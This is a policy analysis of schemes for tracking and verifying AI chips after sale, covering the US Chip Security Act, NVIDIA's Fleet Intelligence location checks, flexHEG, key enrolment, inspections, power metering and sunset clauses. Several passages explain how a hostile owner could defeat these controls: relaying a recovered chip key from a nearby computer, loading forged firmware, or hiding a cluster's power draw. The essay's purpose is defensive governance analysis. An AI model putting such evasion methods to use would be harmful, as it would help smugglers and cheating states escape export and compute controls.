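US lawmakers and NVIDIA are setting up ways to track AI chips after sale. Some rely on keys in deployed chips, so they will fail once attackers can forge those keys' signatures. Others need no key, or need hardware that nobody has built yet.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill meant to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. The first version (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. A House committee approved a later version 42–0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act*, a wtfvote.us page that tracks the bill.

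Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, then proposed adding the bill to the annual defence bill. This text gives Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, which must reliably show whether somebody has diverted the chip. Commerce can accept any of these:

- On-site audits or inventories.
- Periodic statements from a US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips.
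- Location checks in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server.
- Any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence.

The bill's "attestations" are statements by a company, not reports signed by a chip. Only the location checks would normally need a key in the chip, and existing chips could do them with new software or firmware. The bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a location check that needs new hardware. It also exempts chips inside the United States.

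On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other export bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the final text could appear within days. Before that news, the head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the Act to need only ten more staff and $12 million up to 2031.

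### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for monitoring GPUs, in 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, compared with about 38 million accelerators sold by all vendors since 2022.

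Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A delay limits how far away the responder can be, because light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, whatever answered is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip.

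However, the delay only shows where the key is. An owner who has recovered a chip's P-384 identity key can put it on a cheap computer in Singapore, which answers on time while the chip runs in China. The owner can therefore hide smuggling from any location check that relies on that key.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best and cannot show who is using a chip remotely. It also reports that the tool's attestation works only on Blackwell GPUs and their Vera Rubin successors. The H100 can sign reports too, so this limit seems to come from the tool. Without signed reports, the tool relies on data from the server, which a dishonest owner could already falsify.

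NVIDIA's trade association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Other proposals would have the chip itself enforce rules. Foster plans a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip can connect. NVIDIA opposes remote shut-down and argued, in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), that kill switches would give hackers a way in. Forgeable signatures strengthen that argument, because anyone who recovered the key that signs shut-down commands could switch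 off every chip that obeys them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms, including an off-switch design by Petrie. The design spreads 10,000 small blocks across the chip, and each one checks a licence before its part of the chip can work. The blocks have fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so together they would add less than 1% to a chip like the H100. But they check ECDSA signatures against public keys in ROM, so a future chip with this design would have the same flaw as today's: anyone who recovered the matching private key could license every such chip, and no update could change the check.

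A more ambitious proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor decides which computations the main chip may run, under signed rules that an authority could update every ten minutes or so. Sensors around the hardware permanently disable it if they detect tampering. In the talk *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple (known as davidad) advises designers to include the best post-quantum accelerator they can, because "you might need that before the hardware lifetime is up". This accelerator is a circuit that runs post-quantum algorithms fast enough to keep up with the chip's traffic.

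The advice fits the evidence on service lives, but the chip needs more than an accelerator. The boot ROM that starts the secure processor must also check a post-quantum signature, or an attacker could load forged firmware that ignores the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues suggest an open-source root of trust such as OpenTitan, whose ROM can already check such signatures.

These designs are mostly for future chips. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work started in January 2027, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A regulator could use the H100's existing operation counters much sooner, but firmware can access them, so forged firmware could probably falsify the count.

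One version of flexHEG might help existing chips. Dalrymple says the original plan was to demonstrate it with a current NVIDIA processor and a separate secure processor. A tamper-detecting enclosure around both could give an old GPU a post-quantum identity without using its fused key. Someone trustworthy would have to install each enclosure, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how passing all the GPU's traffic through a second processor would affect its speed.

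### Compulsory enrolment before a cut-off date

A regulator could announce that it will reject any chip without an enrolled post-quantum key from, for example, 2030. Enrolment, in which the old key signs the new one while the old key is still secure, is the only option that restores remote proof of both identity and firmware on chips already sold. It requires NVIDIA to write the firmware and issue certificates, operators to install the firmware, and verifiers to stop trusting the old root.

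Installing the update takes nine minutes for each tray of eight GPUs, so updating 10,000 GPUs would take 1,500 GPU-hours, which would cost about $4,000 at the September 2026 rental price. Moving customers' work and testing the update would cost more, and NVIDIA's engineering work would cost the most.

NVIDIA and the US government could make enrolment hard to avoid by making it a condition of new purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. Since November, sellers have also needed a US licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval.

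A hostile owner can refuse, or can enrol and later copy the new key with forged firmware if the ROM does not protect it.

### Trade-in or retirement

Taking old chips out of service removes the need to verify them. It requires owners to hand them over and somebody to pay.

A fair price for buying out a chip is roughly what it would still have earned after running costs. If an H100's rent falls from $2.75 an hour by 18% a year, as the A100's has on average, it would be about $1.24 in the autumn of 2030. With running costs of $0.70 an hour, scaled up from the A100's by power draw, the chip would then earn about another $6,000 before it stopped being worth running. Buying out 10,000 fully rented H100s at that point would cost about $60 million, and buying them out today would cost several times as much.

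In a trade-in, a hostile owner might hand in dead chips and keep the working ones. The buyer can prevent this by timing a large calculation on each chip before destroying it, a test that needs no key. But a trade-in cannot collect chips that the owner has never declared.

### Lower trust for older chips

Verifiers can also keep accepting old chips, but only for decisions that would still be acceptable if the report were forged. For example, a cloud company could offer its H100s for ordinary work and move secret models to newer hardware. Verifiers can do this without anyone's permission. It limits the damage from forged reports but doesn't make the old chips' attestation trustworthy again.

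Under an agreement, lower trust in a chip could mean assuming it is used for whatever the agreement restricts. Suppose a country is allowed to use up to 50,000 GPUs for training. It trains on 40,000 verified chips and has 20,000 old ones that it says only run finished models. The other side counts all 20,000 as training chips, which puts the country 10,000 over the limit. The country must then retire some of the old chips or let inspectors in.

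Under worst-case counting, an honest owner loses the use of chips that were following the rules. A hostile owner gains nothing by forging reports, since they are ignored, but can still hide chips. The method therefore needs a reliable total of chips from another source, such as sales records.

### Lists and keys held by the vendor

Verifiers can use a frozen certificate list to keep rejecting chips that don't exist, and a real chip can keep proving its identity with a secret key it shares with the vendor. Both options need the vendor's cooperation. The list takes almost no work, but the vendor has to guard the shared keys for years.

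The Chip Security Act could provide a list that does not depend entirely on NVIDIA. It allows Commerce to record the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that this record should be compulsory because a later treaty could use it. If the record also included a hash of each chip's public key, it would serve as a frozen list for exported chips.

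A hostile owner with a fast quantum computer can break the listed keys one at a time and might use forged firmware to copy a shared key. An owner with influence over the vendor could get the vendor to forge responses made with shared keys.

### Physical inspection, seals and guarded sites

Inspectors can confirm that a real accelerator is in the rack without relying on a signature. They connect a trusted computer directly to the device and time a calculation that a cheaper machine could not finish as quickly. NVIDIA already visits some customers after delivery to check that its products are where they should be.

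Inspectors don't have to test every chip. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing, a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips are missing, inspecting a random sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of catching the owner, and the same chance requires a sample of 299 if only 1% are missing. These sample sizes barely depend on fleet size, so inspecting a large data centre takes little more work than inspecting a small one.

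The owner must not know the inspection date in advance. Rehman objects that the Act requires only "periodic" audits, which would give an owner time to move things before the auditors arrive. The owner must also have no time to bring in chips from another site once the inspectors have picked their sample.

Checking firmware takes longer. An inspector has to rewrite the flash directly, restart the chip and seal the server. At half an hour per GPU, a sample of 299 takes about 150 hours, or four days for a team of five. Inspectors would have to do this for all 10,000 GPUs to be sure that none still ran forged firmware. That would take 5,000 hours, the same time the owner would need to forge them all.

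A seal on a server can show that someone opened it, but can't prevent them from doing so. Guards or cameras at the entrances can cover the time between inspections. Ansari argues that verification should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because no hardware is completely tamper-proof. A hostile owner can still learn to copy the seals, use an undeclared site or refuse entry, although the other side would at least know from a refusal that something is wrong.

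Inspections are laborious and intrusive. Owners will fear that inspectors might steal their models, and states will not want foreigners near military systems.

### Power use and network traffic

A power meter limits how much computing an owner can hide, whatever its chips report. One megawatt can run at most about 1,400 H100s, and each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A one-megawatt site would need at least

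10²⁵ / (1,430 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 7 million seconds,

or 81 days, to reach that number. If the owner might secretly have installed more efficient chips, the verifier has to base the limit on those instead.

Utilities already meter power use at large sites, so collecting this evidence costs little and mainly requires their cooperation. But Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. Classifiers that also use network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against an owner trying to evade them.

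Network monitoring can help limit training spread over several sites. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data, so inspectors who meter the cables leaving a building can limit how much its chips contribute to a run elsewhere, as long as they are sure there are no other cables.

A hostile owner can hide a small cluster's power use by generating its own electricity or putting the cluster inside a large factory. Seven hundred H100s draw about half a megawatt, which is 0.5% of a 100-megawatt site's power and could be mistaken for variation caused by the weather. Infrared imaging from outside can reveal large undeclared data centres, but not clusters of that size.

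### Sunset clauses in laws and agreements

A sunset clause sets a date on which a rule stops accepting P-384 reports unless the parties renew it. This keeps the rule from treating forgeable reports as proof just because nobody updated it, though it doesn't restore trust in the chips. The clause is easy to draft, but if no replacement is ready when acceptance ends, honest owners can no longer use their reports as proof.

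The Chip Security Act has no such clause for its mechanisms. The techniques used to meet its initial requirement must be "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. If it becomes law in December 2026, Commerce has until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and could then take until December 2030 to require them. Rehman criticises this four-year wait. Commerce could also decide to require nothing further. If it does require a stronger mechanism, the requirement would apply only to chips that an owner exports or transfers afterwards.

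The assessment has to estimate what it would cost to defeat each mechanism at scale. Commerce could use the assessment to consider quantum attacks and set an expiry date for location checks that rely on elliptic-curve keys.

If a clause simply ends an agreement's acceptance of attestation in 2031, a state that wants to cheat can block every substitute and wait for that date. The clause should instead switch to a fallback that the parties have already accepted, such as inspections or worst-case counting, and let either side trigger the switch early if an attack becomes known.

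### Post-quantum requirements for new sales

A government can refuse to allow the sale or export of accelerators that lack post-quantum secure boot and a post-quantum identity. This does not fix chips already deployed, but it stops the number of vulnerable chips from growing. Chip designers have to cooperate, and buyers may have to wait for suitable products. The extra silicon should cost little, since OpenTitan's post-quantum boot check fits in a small ROM.

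Timing matters more than anything a regulator does about the H100. We again assume that chips have a median life of seven years and that sales of computing power grow 1.5-fold a year.

| Vendors stop selling vulnerable chips at the end of | Vulnerable share of computing power, end of 2032 |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 3% |
| 2028 | 13% |
| 2030 | 39% |

The Chip Security Act is poorly suited to imposing this requirement, because it cannot be read as ordering hardware changes for location checks. Congress could pass a separate law, or Commerce could try to use its other export powers, which the Act leaves intact.

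A hostile owner can still open a chip that has good signatures and read its secrets, but has to do so chip by chip.

### Three kinds of owner

The options depend on who holds the chips. The table covers a cloud company that wants its customers to trust it, a rival state that has joined an agreement but might cheat, and an owner of smuggled chips.

| Option | Cooperative cloud company | Rival state in an agreement | Owner of smuggled chips |
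|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory enrolment | Works | Works only if the ROM protects the new key | Fails, because the owner stays away |
| Trade-in or retirement | Works, but seldom necessary | Works under supervision | Possible only as a voluntary buy-back |
| Lower trust | Works | Works if the count of chips is reliable | Denies the owner some customers |
| Vendor's lists | Works | Limits invented chips for a while | Helps to identify missing chips |
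| Vendor's shared keys | Works | Fails if either side distrusts the vendor | Fails |
| Inspection, seals and guards | Works, mostly through ordinary audits | Works at declared sites | Works only after somebody finds the site |
| Power and network monitoring | Seldom necessary | Supports inspections | May reveal large sites |
| Sunset clause | Works | Works with an agreed fallback | No effect |
| Post-quantum rule for new sales | Works | Works for designs that both sides have checked | Helps against future smuggling only |

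The cloud company should enrol its chips, publish the results and keep ordinary physical security. These measures protect well against outsiders, who are its likely attackers. The company can keep using the few chips that miss enrolment for ordinary work until they are due for replacement.

A rival state may have its own quantum computer and could use it to forge reports from its old chips, so those reports would be largely unreliable after Q-day. An agreement would have to rely on inspection, supervised retirement and worst-case counting. NVIDIA's software is unlikely to replace these measures. China's government has already denounced the three US chip bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and it would be very unlikely to accept an American company as the sole judge of what its data centres contain. NVIDIA also has no records of chips that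 China designs itself.

Smuggled chips are the hardest case because outsiders don't know where they are. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers containing its chips into China. A register backed by surprise inspections could at least show which chips have left their declared sites. Without inspections, forged answers to location checks could hide the fact that chips had moved. A buy-back without penalties might attract some owners, but the price would have to match what the chips earn in a country where replacements are scarce. The remaining options are to look for large sites and wait for the chips to wear out.

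### Reasons to do less

Chips sold up to 2026 will mostly be too weak to matter by the early 2030s, and a regulator concerned only with the very largest training runs could probably ignore them by then. But their share of global computing power doesn't show who owns them. Smugglers and states under export controls may still depend on these chips when everyone else has moved on, and a regulator has most reason to check those owners.

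Regulators should also be wary of ordering replacements, because vendors would profit from them. Replacing 10,000 GPUs at $25,000 each would bring a vendor $250 million, about four times the estimated cost of buying out the old ones in 2030. NVIDIA knows whether an H100 can safely hold a post-quantum key, and would sell more chips if the H100 could not. A regulator should therefore have an independent laboratory check what NVIDIA says about this before ordering any replacement.

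Physical verification may be necessary whether or not signatures can be forged, because attestation cannot reveal undeclared chips and an owner with a laboratory can attack the hardware directly. For an agreement between rival states, this is a good reason to fund inspectors before enrolment. It is less persuasive for commercial clouds, where thousands of customers cannot each send someone to inspect a server. Even under a treaty, inspectors may visit only a few times a year, while chips with secure keys can report every hour.
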